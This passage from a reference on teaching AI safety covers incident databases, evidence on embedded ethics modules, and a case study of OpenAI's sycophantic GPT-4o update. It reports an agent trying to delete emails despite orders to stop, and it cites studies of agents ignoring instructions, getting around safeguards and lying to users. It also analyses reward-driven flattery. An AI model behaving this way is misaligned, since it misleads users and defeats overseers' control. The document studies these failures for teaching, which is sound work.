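For scalable oversight, the problem of objectives that are impractical to check often, they chose IBM's Watson. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version that privacy law barred from using patient records, so it worked from guidelines and journal articles instead. In 2018, the guidelines for lung cancer changed because of a new drug, based on a trial with 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. This may be their most useful example for joining the system-level and agent-level views. The agent-level cause is that Watson relied on a poor substitute for patients' experience, and the system-level cause is the rule about who may see medical records.

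The third category, negative side effects, covers harm that designers did not anticipate. Raji and Dobbe contrast this category with a lawsuit accusing Netflix of exposing customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They argue that a company may foresee such harm and accept it because it falls on other people.

Their selection favours their conclusion because it leaves out reward hacking and distributional shift, where an agent-level explanation usually has most to offer. They call the work an initial investigation. Their cases also come from years when no deployed system could plan around its supervisors. A class could repeat the exercise in both directions. Half the students would take an alignment category and look for what it misses in an accident report. The other half would take an official finding, such as "inadequate safety culture", and look for what it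 fails to explain about the machine. In the Uber case, the second group would soon ask why the software did not expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

### Which failures reach the record

Raji and Dobbe argue that safety research can get only so far by speculating, and that researchers need to test the problems they study against real cases. One objection is that students who learn from past cases may prepare for the failures of past systems, such as crashes and biased classifiers, and overlook agents that work around their supervisors.

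This objection was strong in early 2023, when the Carnegie Mellon students used the database. Most of the incidents they chose involved technologies such as cars, social media and facial recognition. The objection is somewhat weaker now. In mid-2026, editors added an incident in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the database also has entries on Anthropic models that reached real companies' systems during security tests. Teachers can now find recorded incidents in which the main question is why a model did what it did.

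But such cases are still a small part of the record. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026, with 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse and 27 under scams and impersonation. Several of the 11 are about criminals using AI. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, warns that the groups reflect what the editors looked into and do not show how often harms occur. For example, at least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo because reports about its election led Atherton to work back through the local press. If a class repeated the Carnegie Mellon exercise on this batch, with the 11 entries scattered at random, nearly half the students would get a page of ten incidents that included none of the 11. In 2023, random pages were a sensible way to spread students across the years, but a teacher who wants agent cases now has to assign them.

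Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that databases that rely on news miss this kind of failure because reporters favour stories that are emotive or involve deaths, and because entries can take weeks or months to appear. They instead searched the social network X for posts in which people shared conversations with AI systems. From more than 183,000 transcripts they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while the number of posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold. None was catastrophic, but in some, agents ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards or lied to users.

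The figure needs careful explanation in a classroom. The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a term that can cover a single open action against a user's wishes, whereas scheming means covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. People can fake screenshots, and more people were probably using agents by March than in October, which could explain part of any increase. But unlike news reports, the transcripts record what the agent wrote and did. They contain less about the organisation around the agent, so a teacher could pair each transcript with a well-reported accident and ask students to compare what they can learn from each.

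No improvement in the record would fully answer the objection. An agent that hides its behaviour well leaves no incident to study, and nobody can collect examples of a catastrophe that has not happened. For those risks, students need invented scenarios such as the one Mylius analysed with STPA. Real incidents can make such scenarios more believable by showing which steps have already occurred.

### No full course so far

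No university or training organisation seems to have published a full AI safety course built on incidents. Courses use them as illustrations or for single classes. USC's *Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS)* is meant to include case studies and real incidents but is not organised around them. *AI Ethics and Accountability*, from the workplace training company KnowledgeCity, is entirely about incidents and how people resolved them and could have prevented them, but it has only three lessons and lasts 14 minutes.

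One obstacle is that incidents don't happen in a sensible teaching order. Kong's students had sessions on machine learning and language models before they analysed a failure. Without that introduction, a teacher would have to explain training halfway through the first case. A harder problem is that few AI incidents are well documented. For a fatal car crash, students can read an official investigation that covers the machine, the driver and the company, but most AI incidents have only a few news articles. The European Union's AI Act now requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, but companies send them to the authorities rather than publishing them. If regulators published redacted versions with the logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, students could check their answers to the first added question instead of guessing.

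## Evidence from computing ethics: teaching inside technical courses or apart from them

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of AI safety courses with different structures. The surveys from Harvard and Tokyo and the incident database study at Carnegie Mellon each describe one group of students, so they can't show whether another structure would have worked better. The closest evidence comes from computing and engineering departments, which have to decide whether to teach ethics and other social questions inside technical courses or in separate ones.

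There are reasonable arguments both for teaching ethics inside technical courses and for teaching it separately. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) reports that a growing number of scholars think separate teaching strengthens students' impression that ethics is not really part of computer science. In *The Effectiveness of Ethics Education*, May and Luth (2012) expected separate courses to work better because students spend more time on ethical problems and can practise handling them. AI safety teachers face a similar choice between giving the system-level view its own weeks and bringing it into the lectures on training and testing.

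### How the embedded model works

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme adds short ethics sessions to existing computing courses, with philosophers and computer scientists working together. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that lecturers in the pilot found the sessions only a modest burden.

The University of Toronto, where Lebenhaft teaches hazard analysis, has a similar programme in computer science. Each module pairs a technical concept with an ethical one, according to the university's *Modules*. One covers addiction and the design of computer games. Another, for a first-year programming course, uses COVID-19 contact tracing, where an algorithm that protects public health may reduce people's privacy. Students prepare before class and do a short written task worth 1% of their grade. In class, they argue on behalf of a group the teacher has assigned them, such as health professionals or people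 who put privacy first.

A teacher could do the same with the refund agent. Right after a lecture on training models from customer ratings, while students still remember how the training works, half the class could speak for the trainers and half for the reviewers.

### Gains in interest and confidence

Harvard surveyed students after each session in its pilot. In every course, over 80% agreed that the session was interesting, and in all but two classes over 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. These results are encouraging for anyone starting such a programme, but they measure only satisfaction.

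Toronto's first evaluation compared a course that included two ethics modules (217 students in the study) with one that had none (624 students), according to *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of the 2022 paper by Horton and colleagues. At the start and end, both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them.

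| Average score (maximum 42) | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Course with two modules | 28.14 | 32.39 |
| Course without modules | 27.87 | 28.21 |

The students who had the modules gained 3.9 points more than the others, or nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation, a large gain for two classes. Horton and colleagues did not assign students to courses at random, and the groups differed. For example, 24% of the students with modules were women, compared with 38% of the others. The groups' nearly equal starting scores make this less of a concern. But students rated themselves, and some may have guessed which answers the teachers hoped for.

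*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive findings from a Northeastern University programme that builds values analysis into computing courses, but warns that the approach has spread faster than the evidence for it. Teachers at Virginia Tech added ethics assignments to three computing courses in spring 2024, and *Embedded Ethics in CS* reports that students in two of the courses became more confident in their knowledge.

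The University of Toronto has also studied whether several modules work better than one. As Abdalla and colleagues summarise the results, the gain from a first module was repeatable, but several modules in one semester raised confidence no further. Scores fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back to their earlier level. According to the abstract in the university's *Publications and Presentations*, a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence. The abstract does not cover what students can do, which a second module could improve without raising their confidence.

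### Tests of reasoning

The studies that tested students' reasoning found less. Several used the Defining Issues Test. Students read five dilemmas, such as whether a father should steal food for his starving family, and rate how important 12 considerations are in each. They score higher if they give more weight to general principles than to personal interest.

*Engineering Ethical Curricula* (Drake, Griffin and colleagues, 2005) used this test at the Georgia Institute of Technology to compare a full-term ethics course with an ethics module inside an engineering course. The longer 2006 version reports 129 students in the full course, 109 in the engineering course and 26 in a comparison group that had no ethics teaching. The module consisted of two lectures, two short cases in class and a group assignment. Neither taught group improved more than the comparison group, but that group was so small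 that the study would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about a third of the time.

May and Luth compared the same three arrangements among science and engineering students at three universities in the American Midwest. The table shows average scores at the end of term, adjusted for students' starting scores and some differences between the groups.

| Measure | No ethics teaching | Ethics inside a technical course | Separate ethics course |
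|---|---|---|---|
| Defining Issues Test | 42.5 | 42.9 | 40.8 |
| Knowledge of research ethics (30 questions) | 15.6 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Seeing other people's point of view (1 to 7) | 4.96 | 5.34 | 5.30 |
| Confidence in handling ethical problems (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Moral courage (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Finding meaning in acting ethically (1 to 7) | 5.62 | 6.13 | 5.83 |

The first two rows are test scores, and the other four are students' self-ratings. Ethics teaching made no clear difference to the test scores. It raised the first three self-ratings by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, whether it was taught inside a technical course or separately. The last self-rating rose slightly at most, and only with the embedded teaching.

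This is the most useful comparison of the two structures, but it can't settle which is better. Of 422 possible participants, 150 completed at least one measure at both the start and the end of term, and most rows are based on 20 to 40 students per group. The embedded courses also seem to have contained a lot of ethics, since their students rated its presence at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the separate courses. May and Luth cite a 2009 review of ethics teaching in medicine, health and psychology, which found that separate courses were more effective and that more rigorous studies reported smaller effects.

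The strongest evidence of a gain in skill comes from *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* (Qi, 2026). Qi randomly assigned 16 classes in Zhengzhou, China, either to a four-week ethics module inside an existing course or to their normal lessons. The 240 students wrote answers about six situations, such as handing in an essay that AI had drafted, and two raters scored the answers without knowing which group a student was in. On a five-point scale, scores in the module classes rose from 2.97 to 3.32, while scores in the other classes stayed at about 2.9. The gap was 0.75 of a standard deviation right after the module and 0.46 four weeks later.

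Qi's test matched what was taught much more closely than the Defining Issues Test does, which probably explains part of the difference. The module's first week covered the principles that recur in AI ethics guidelines, and the raters' scoring guide used the same principles, so students may have learned what the raters were looking for. The module was also about students' own use of AI in their coursework. Still, this is one of the few studies in which students had to produce an answer that someone else judged.

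The kind of work students do may matter more than the number of sessions. Bielby, Harding and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Different Curricular Approaches to Ethics Education on Ethical Reasoning Ability*, surveyed more than 3,000 engineering students at 18 American institutions. Students who had met ethics more often in their engineering courses scored slightly lower on the Defining Issues Test, mainly in the early years of their degrees. Scores were higher among students whose most memorable ethics activity had been more demanding. Those who remembered the most demanding kind, justifying a decision, scored about 3.4 points higher than those who remembered the least demanding kind. A talk by an experienced engineer was associated with lower scores in an introductory course and higher scores in a final-year project course. These are all correlations, and students who reason well may simply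 remember demanding activities better.

### What students do afterwards

Nobody knows how much of this lasts into working life. Toronto's researchers asked students about their work placements and reported signs that the modules had helped them recognise and handle ethical problems there, but called for more assessment. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) points out that nobody has tested the embedded model's main claim, that graduates will reason ethically about what they build, for courses on the theory of computation.

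Mazzola, Roy and Edwards (2026), in *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students' priorities*, surveyed 65 former students of a separate ethics course and 68 from the same graduate programme who had not taken it. Those who took the course gave more priority to meeting the people their work affects. They were also more likely to say they had behaved unethically at least once (35% against 13%), perhaps because they had learned to recognise such behaviour. But the two groups may also have differed before the course began.

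Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught some AI ethics, yet most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical and social issues. One wrote that they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The survey had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so it can't show whether the teaching had any effect. It does show why measuring a rise in stated concern is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

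### Where six AI courses lost the connection

Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, looked at what courses require rather than what students gain. They began with three courses from one AI degree programme and added others from a public collection of technology ethics syllabuses. They found 16 suitable courses and have mapped six in depth. Three are the degree programme's own, on AI literacy, human-centred AI and the design of social technology. The other three cover fairness in machine learning, the law and ethics of responsible AI, and the ethics of natural language processing.

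For each course, they coded the weekly topics, aims and assignments under three headings: technical systems, societal harms, and professional skills such as communication or identifying whom a system affects. They then checked whether the course tied each harm to something specific in the technology, and whether it explicitly assessed the skills.

All six courses covered societal harms but often failed to connect them with the technical content. The more technical courses tended to explain better how a harm arose but said less about how organisations use and govern AI. Courses with more social criticism discussed harms at length without fully explaining how they arose. For example, *Social Technology Design* covered surveillance and content moderation but did not always trace the harms back to choices about data or models. With the refund agent, a more technical course would explain how customer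 ratings taught it to overpay but might never mention the reviewers' screen. A more critical course might discuss the screen without explaining how the agent learned to overpay.

Courses made the best connections when they combined the system, the harm and the skills in one assignment, usually a case or a project. Zare and colleagues ask courses to show how technical, organisational and social decisions together produce a harm, rather than reducing every harm to an algorithm. This is close to what coherence means for an AI safety course.

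They call this work in progress, and they studied documents, not classrooms or students. They also excluded courses that were purely technical or purely about ethics, so the six courses were already attempts to cover both. The gap may well be wider across a whole degree.

### Three fields, three meanings of "sociotechnical"

Part of the difficulty may come from the research that teachers draw on. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that three AI subfields each claim to deal with the social side of technology but mean different things by it, because each grew out of a different fear.

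| Subfield | Danger it starts from | What its researchers try to make precise |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Extinction | Forecasts of what AI will be able to do; whether its objective matches what people want |
| Fair machine learning | Inequity | Criteria for treating people or groups fairly |
| Human-in-the-loop autonomy, such as self-driving cars | Physical accidents | Whether a machine stays under control when people behave unpredictably |

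The first row is mostly the agent-level view. The third has roots in aerospace and accident analysis, as Leveson's work does, but its research on people mostly concerns one person using one machine. On this account, a student who reads papers from all three could learn three definitions of a social problem without reading about anyone like the shop's support manager.

In 2021, Andrus and colleagues could criticize AI safety for its thought experiments about robots that make paperclips, but its researchers now also study agents that companies have deployed. The inconsistency remains, though. Barez's "sociotechnical" day at Oxford was mostly about governments and economies, while Henderson's half-session at Princeton covered how particular uses of AI should change the design of algorithms.

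Andrus and colleagues also use a list of "abstraction traps" from earlier work. The framing trap is to leave part of the real system out of the model, and the portability trap is to reuse a solution where it doesn't fit. The formalism trap is to expect mathematics to capture everything that matters to people. The ripple effect trap is to ignore how people and institutions change in response to a technology, and the solutionism trap is to assume that a technical fix is enough. They recommend going through the traps in reverse, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing at all. The shop would then have to consider letting clerks handle disputed refunds before discussing a better reward.

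They doubt that such a list, or courses borrowed from philosophy and law, can teach students to anticipate problems. They propose clinical training for graduate students, modeled on medical and legal clinics. Students would work with real clients for a long time under a professor's supervision, and learn to decide what belongs inside a system's boundary and to defend that decision to the people it affects.

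Andrus and colleagues leave the practical details to later work and do not report a trial. In a clinic at the shop, students would see the reviewers' screen and the sales target within days. They would probably learn much less about the agent's training, because a shop that buys its model from a supplier has no training records. Clinics would therefore teach more of the system-level view, as news reports do, unless a developer also took part.

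### What carries over to AI safety courses

Short sessions inside technical courses can raise students' interest and confidence, and this is plausibly the finding that carries over best. Teachers of a technical alignment course could reasonably expect the same from two or three sessions on organisations. The gains may fade, which is a reason to spread the sessions out. Bielby and colleagues found that demanding activities are associated with better reasoning, which fits what Zare and colleagues found in the best-connected syllabuses. One assignment that requires students to defend a diagnosis is therefore probably more useful than several extra lectures.

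Toronto's finding that more modules add little is less likely to carry over. Students' confidence may stop rising after one discussion of privacy, but STPA takes more than an afternoon to learn. A department that copied Toronto's number of modules could produce students who feel able to analyse an organisation but have no method for doing it.

The biggest obstacle is that ethics modules rarely give students competing technical explanations of the same failure. In the contact-tracing module, both sides can accept the same account of how the app works and argue about whether its benefits justify the loss of privacy. In the refund case, the trainer and the support manager disagree about why the money went missing, and so about whether to pay for retraining or for a better refund tool. Students in such modules can get very good at weighing interests without testing one explanation against another.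 The study by May and Luth found similar results for embedded and separate teaching, but neither group had to join the two views, so we can learn little from those results about joining them.

Qi's method is easier to apply to AI safety courses than Qi's results. Students could explain an unfamiliar AI failure before a course, straight afterwards and a month later. Two raters who did not know which course a student had taken would check each explanation for a cause in the model's training, a cause in the organisation, and evidence that could distinguish between the two. Qi estimated that 16 classes were enough to detect a gain of about half a standard deviation. Few universities have 16 parallel classes on AI safety, but BlueDot teaches in discussion groups of about eight people. It could randomly assign some groups to a version of its course that returns to the same incident in every unit.

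## One incident taught under each design

Until someone runs a randomised trial with a test like Qi's, teachers can compare the six designs only on paper, and the fairest way is to apply each to the same failure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. This case suits the comparison because the failure began in training and got through OpenAI's review, and OpenAI published two accounts of it. The analysis below is this reference's own, and none of the courses in earlier sections seems to have taught the incident this way.

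### What OpenAI changed, tested and withdrew

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm what users believe or want to hear, even when the users are wrong.

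Four kinds of check stood between the new model and the public.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No reported problem | Those that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers found the model "slightly off" | A subjective doubt, with no score attached |
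| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it | Measured approval and use |

OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and decided to launch. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

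OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The programmer Simon Willison criticised that account as thin, but he later compared the longer one of 2 May to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails (Willison, 2025).

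Later reporting complicates both accounts. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three said that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. OpenAI had written that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both statements could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally reporting it. The journalists also found that the March version OpenAI returned to was itself sycophantic.

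### Two explanations and the question between them

On the agent-level view, users reward agreement and training amplifies whatever users reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief earns one reward and every answer that corrects it earns another. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers from *p* to *q*:

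$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\beta g}$$

Here *g* is how much more reward agreement earns than correction, and *β* is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose *β* is 1 and a model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time before training. A correction earns one point more than agreement under the main signal, but agreement earns two points more than a correction under the thumbs-up data. If the thumbs-up data have a tenth of the total weight, *g* is −0.7 and training cuts agreement to about 18%. If they have half the weight, *g* is 0.5 and agreement rises to about 41%. Training increases agreement whenever the thumbs-up data have more than a third of the weight. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits OpenAI's description, in which the main signal stopped holding sycophancy back.

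Experiments support the premise that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those with the sycophantic model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, although they became less willing to repair the conflict. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

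The cause of the April failure is still less certain than the mechanism. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. A designer at the company said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of cases of AI misbehaviour, attributes the failure to a badly calibrated feedback loop, an instance of Goodhart's law. It also treats the model as healthy before the update, which is hard to reconcile with the reporting on the March version.

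A system-level explanation starts with the review. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process did not include a test for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success by April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) adds that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and had reportedly cut the time for safety testing. These facts are relevant to the company's priorities, but the brief does not show that the lost staff or testing time would have gone to reviewing the chatbot's personality.

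Students should end up asking why a change in reward passed a review that had warning signs, and neither explanation answers that alone. Part of the answer is that OpenAI added thumbs-up data to the training and also measured it in A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Approval could therefore be expected to rise whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering. The agent-level view explains why the good A/B result was weak evidence, and the system-level view explains why the people deciding on the launch trusted it over their own testers.

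In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. When challenged, the model was right 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no added instructions, and 8.7% if told to flatter. In separate conversations about policy and writing, users rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the ordinary and heavily flattering versions similarly. Extra flattery therefore does not always increase approval, but a company that tracked only approval could have missed the fall in accuracy from 59.6% to 8.7%.

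### What students could answer in each course

In a course ordered by level, such as the one built on Hendrycks's textbook, students would meet the update in the chapter on single agents and explain what the model had learned. In the safety engineering chapter, the teacher could ask them to draw OpenAI's four checks as slices of Swiss cheese and look for holes that line up. A good answer would note that both the training and the A/B test relied partly on approval. Students could also use the risk equation to see why a small trial misses rare harms. If flattery seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 50,000 users would have about a 60% chance of including no such case, while a release to 500 million would harm 5,000 people. In the chapter on collective action, students would consider whether a company that holds back a popular update loses users to a rival. They could answer the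 joint question by the safety engineering chapter, as long as the teacher returned there to the incident from the single-agent chapter.

Students in a system-safety course would draw the people who approve launches as the controller, "release the update" as the command, and the test results as feedback. They would then ask what those people believed, and might answer that the approvers thought a model users liked was serving users well. STPA's prompts would lead the students to the missing sycophancy test. Because one prompt is to check whether a command stops too soon, they would also find that the rollback ended at a version with the same fault, which OpenAI does not mention in either of its accounts. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

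These students would have more trouble explaining why the feedback was misleading. Without a lesson on reward hacking, some would probably recommend a larger A/B test, which would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

A design with separate weeks would split the incident across sessions. On Harvard's 2025 schedule, its parts would fall into four sessions between September and November, on training, model specifications, reward hacking and emotional reliance. Each week could produce a better partial answer than most other designs. For example, the experiment planned for the session on specifications tested how well models keep to them, so students could have built the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked. Calvin University similarly has students design a small experiment to probe a chatbot for sycophancy. But students can design a good test without learning why a company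 would launch a model without one. In nine weeks of related lectures, no session would have been about that question.

A single sociotechnical unit would probably turn the case into a policy exercise. Georgetown Law's list of open questions would make a good worksheet. It includes who authorised the release, what score an update had to reach and what the company already knew about sycophancy. Students could explain why each answer matters, but they could answer only some of the questions from the public record. Students in Henderson's half-session at Princeton, which covers how social findings should change algorithms, could instead examine the remedy, OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back each day, according to four employees, and people who enjoy flattery may keep coming back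 for months.

The pathway method suits this incident better than it suits gradual disempowerment, because the steps come in order. A reward change makes the model flatter users, the tests miss it, the company launches the model, some users rely on it in long conversations, and a few come to serious harm. Students could look for the step that is easiest to block, probably by adding a sycophancy test before launch. They would have to be careful about attributing harms to this launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but their report covers months of use and more than one version of the model.

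The later history shows that a blocked step may not stay blocked. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Users objected, and OpenAI restored the old model. The head of ChatGPT later told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts. A student on BlueDot's present course might not know which of its three pathways these events fit, since each pathway has an obvious culprit and nobody in this story meant harm.

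An incident course would start with the documents. Students could compare OpenAI's two accounts with the journalists' report, list the contradictions and say what record would settle each one. The messages in the Slack channel matter most because they could show how clearly testers understood the problem. If testers named it and managers overruled them, the company needed to give testers more authority. It needed a better test if they only had a vague feeling. Students would first need a short lesson on reward signals, or they would blame the whole incident on careless managers.

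Hindsight is the main danger in this design, because students know from the start that launching was a mistake. A teacher could avoid it by handing out only the results OpenAI had on 24 April and asking students whether to launch. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out well, so a student who votes to launch may be reasoning soundly.

### The six designs side by side

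The table judges existing courses as they run now, with the incident added where it would fit most naturally.

| Design | Would the case, or one idea, recur? | Would graded work need both explanations? | Would students meet the conflict between the views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by level | Yes, since reward hacking returns in three chapters | No, students choose their own projects | Partly; the textbook is open about favouring broad measures |
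| System safety | Yes, as a control loop | No | One side of it; alignment research is missing or marginal |
| Separate weeks | In fragments, over nine weeks | No, most projects test models | Mostly about how fast AI will progress |
| Single unit | No, unless the teacher brings it back | No | Seldom |
| Pathway | Yes, within its own pathway | No, a final plan can cover only one | Partly; objections get time, but the layers of defence are taken as given |
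| Incident | Yes, the case is the subject | Possibly, if root causes are marked and both kinds required | Only if the teacher supplies sources that disagree |

All six designs have some version of "no" or "possibly" in the middle column. The incident design scores well for recurrence partly because it exists only as single classes. A whole course of incidents might become a series of unrelated stories.

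### Why the designs differ

The order of topics mainly decides which explanation students try first. Students who have just studied training will look for a better reward, while those who have just drawn a control loop will look for better feedback. Either group can correct its first answer if the course returns to the case later. Order does more harm when there is a long gap between the topics, as there would be at Harvard, or when the course never covers models, as may happen in a system-safety course.

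Graded work probably matters more, though the evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from the syllabus study by Zare and colleagues. It is also easier to change. All six courses could set the same short memo, dated 24 April 2025, advising OpenAI to launch or to wait. Students would have to give one reason based on how the model learned, one based on how the company made the decision, and one piece of evidence that would change their advice. A student who recommended only a bigger A/B test would lose marks under any design. A memo is harder to mark than a replicated experiment, however.

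The teacher's position especially affects what students hear about this case. Barak works part-time on alignment at OpenAI, so he could explain a launch review better than most professors, but he would be judging his employer. According to Harvard's schedule, students should contact him, other staff or the administration if the conflict troubles them. This is a sensible safeguard, but it relies on students to notice what a teacher might have left out. A teacher with no link to the company would be freer to criticise it but would depend more on its published accounts.

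How deep students can go depends on their background. Those who can train a small model could change the weight on an approval signal and watch agreement rise. Officials who have never programmed could still learn to ask a supplier whether it used the same measure for training and testing, which is the central point of the case. Less experienced students need more support with open-ended work. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, Rinberg doubts that the course would have gone as well with only undergraduates, because the loosely specified projects relied on students giving the staff the benefit of the doubt. Younger students would need a template for the memo and a marked example.

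### The case for keeping the views apart

A teacher could still reasonably decide to teach the two views separately, partly because each takes time to learn in depth. The simple formula above leaves out one of the most interesting results in the paper by Shapira and colleagues. Even if agreeing answers earn less reward on average, a few rare ones with extremely high rewards can make a model more sycophantic when training optimises more strongly for reward. Students need probability theory and some hours of work to understand why, and weeks to learn STPA properly. A course that joined the views in every session might have time only for a shallow version of each. Students could then write that OpenAI had bad metrics and a bad culture and believe they had analysed the case.

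Expertise is another reason, since few people can teach both reward modelling and how large organisations make decisions. Students in Rinberg's survey at Harvard often named the guest lectures as a highlight, especially for first-hand accounts from researchers and practitioners. A guest who has investigated accidents is likely to see things in OpenAI's review that an alignment researcher would miss, but would have little to add about the reward.

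The best reason for separate teaching may be that it can preserve honest disagreement. An alignment researcher could argue that OpenAI should have fixed the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it started. A safety engineer could reply that the next bad trait will be something else, and that OpenAI needed a rule letting testers stop a launch. Each remedy has a drawback that its supporters may play down. The penalty would not remove sycophancy the model already had, which matters if the starting point is something like the March version. The rule would hold back good updates whenever testers wrongly objected.

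OpenAI promised changes to both its training and its launch process. A teacher who presents that as the obvious answer may end the argument before students have weighed the costs of those changes. People who hold a view also tend to defend it better than a neutral teacher can. Chooi, Siwek and Wang's notes on Harvard's opening session include a reply from someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* and was asked why the scenario did not put chip export controls first. He thought such controls were probably good, but expected the United States to squander any lead they gave it. A summary of the scenario probably wouldn't include that answer.

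These are good reasons for separate lessons but weaker reasons for separate assignments. A specialist in reward models and a specialist in launch decisions could each teach an excellent class on the April update, and students could leave both without noticing that OpenAI had used thumbs-up data to train the model and then to check it.
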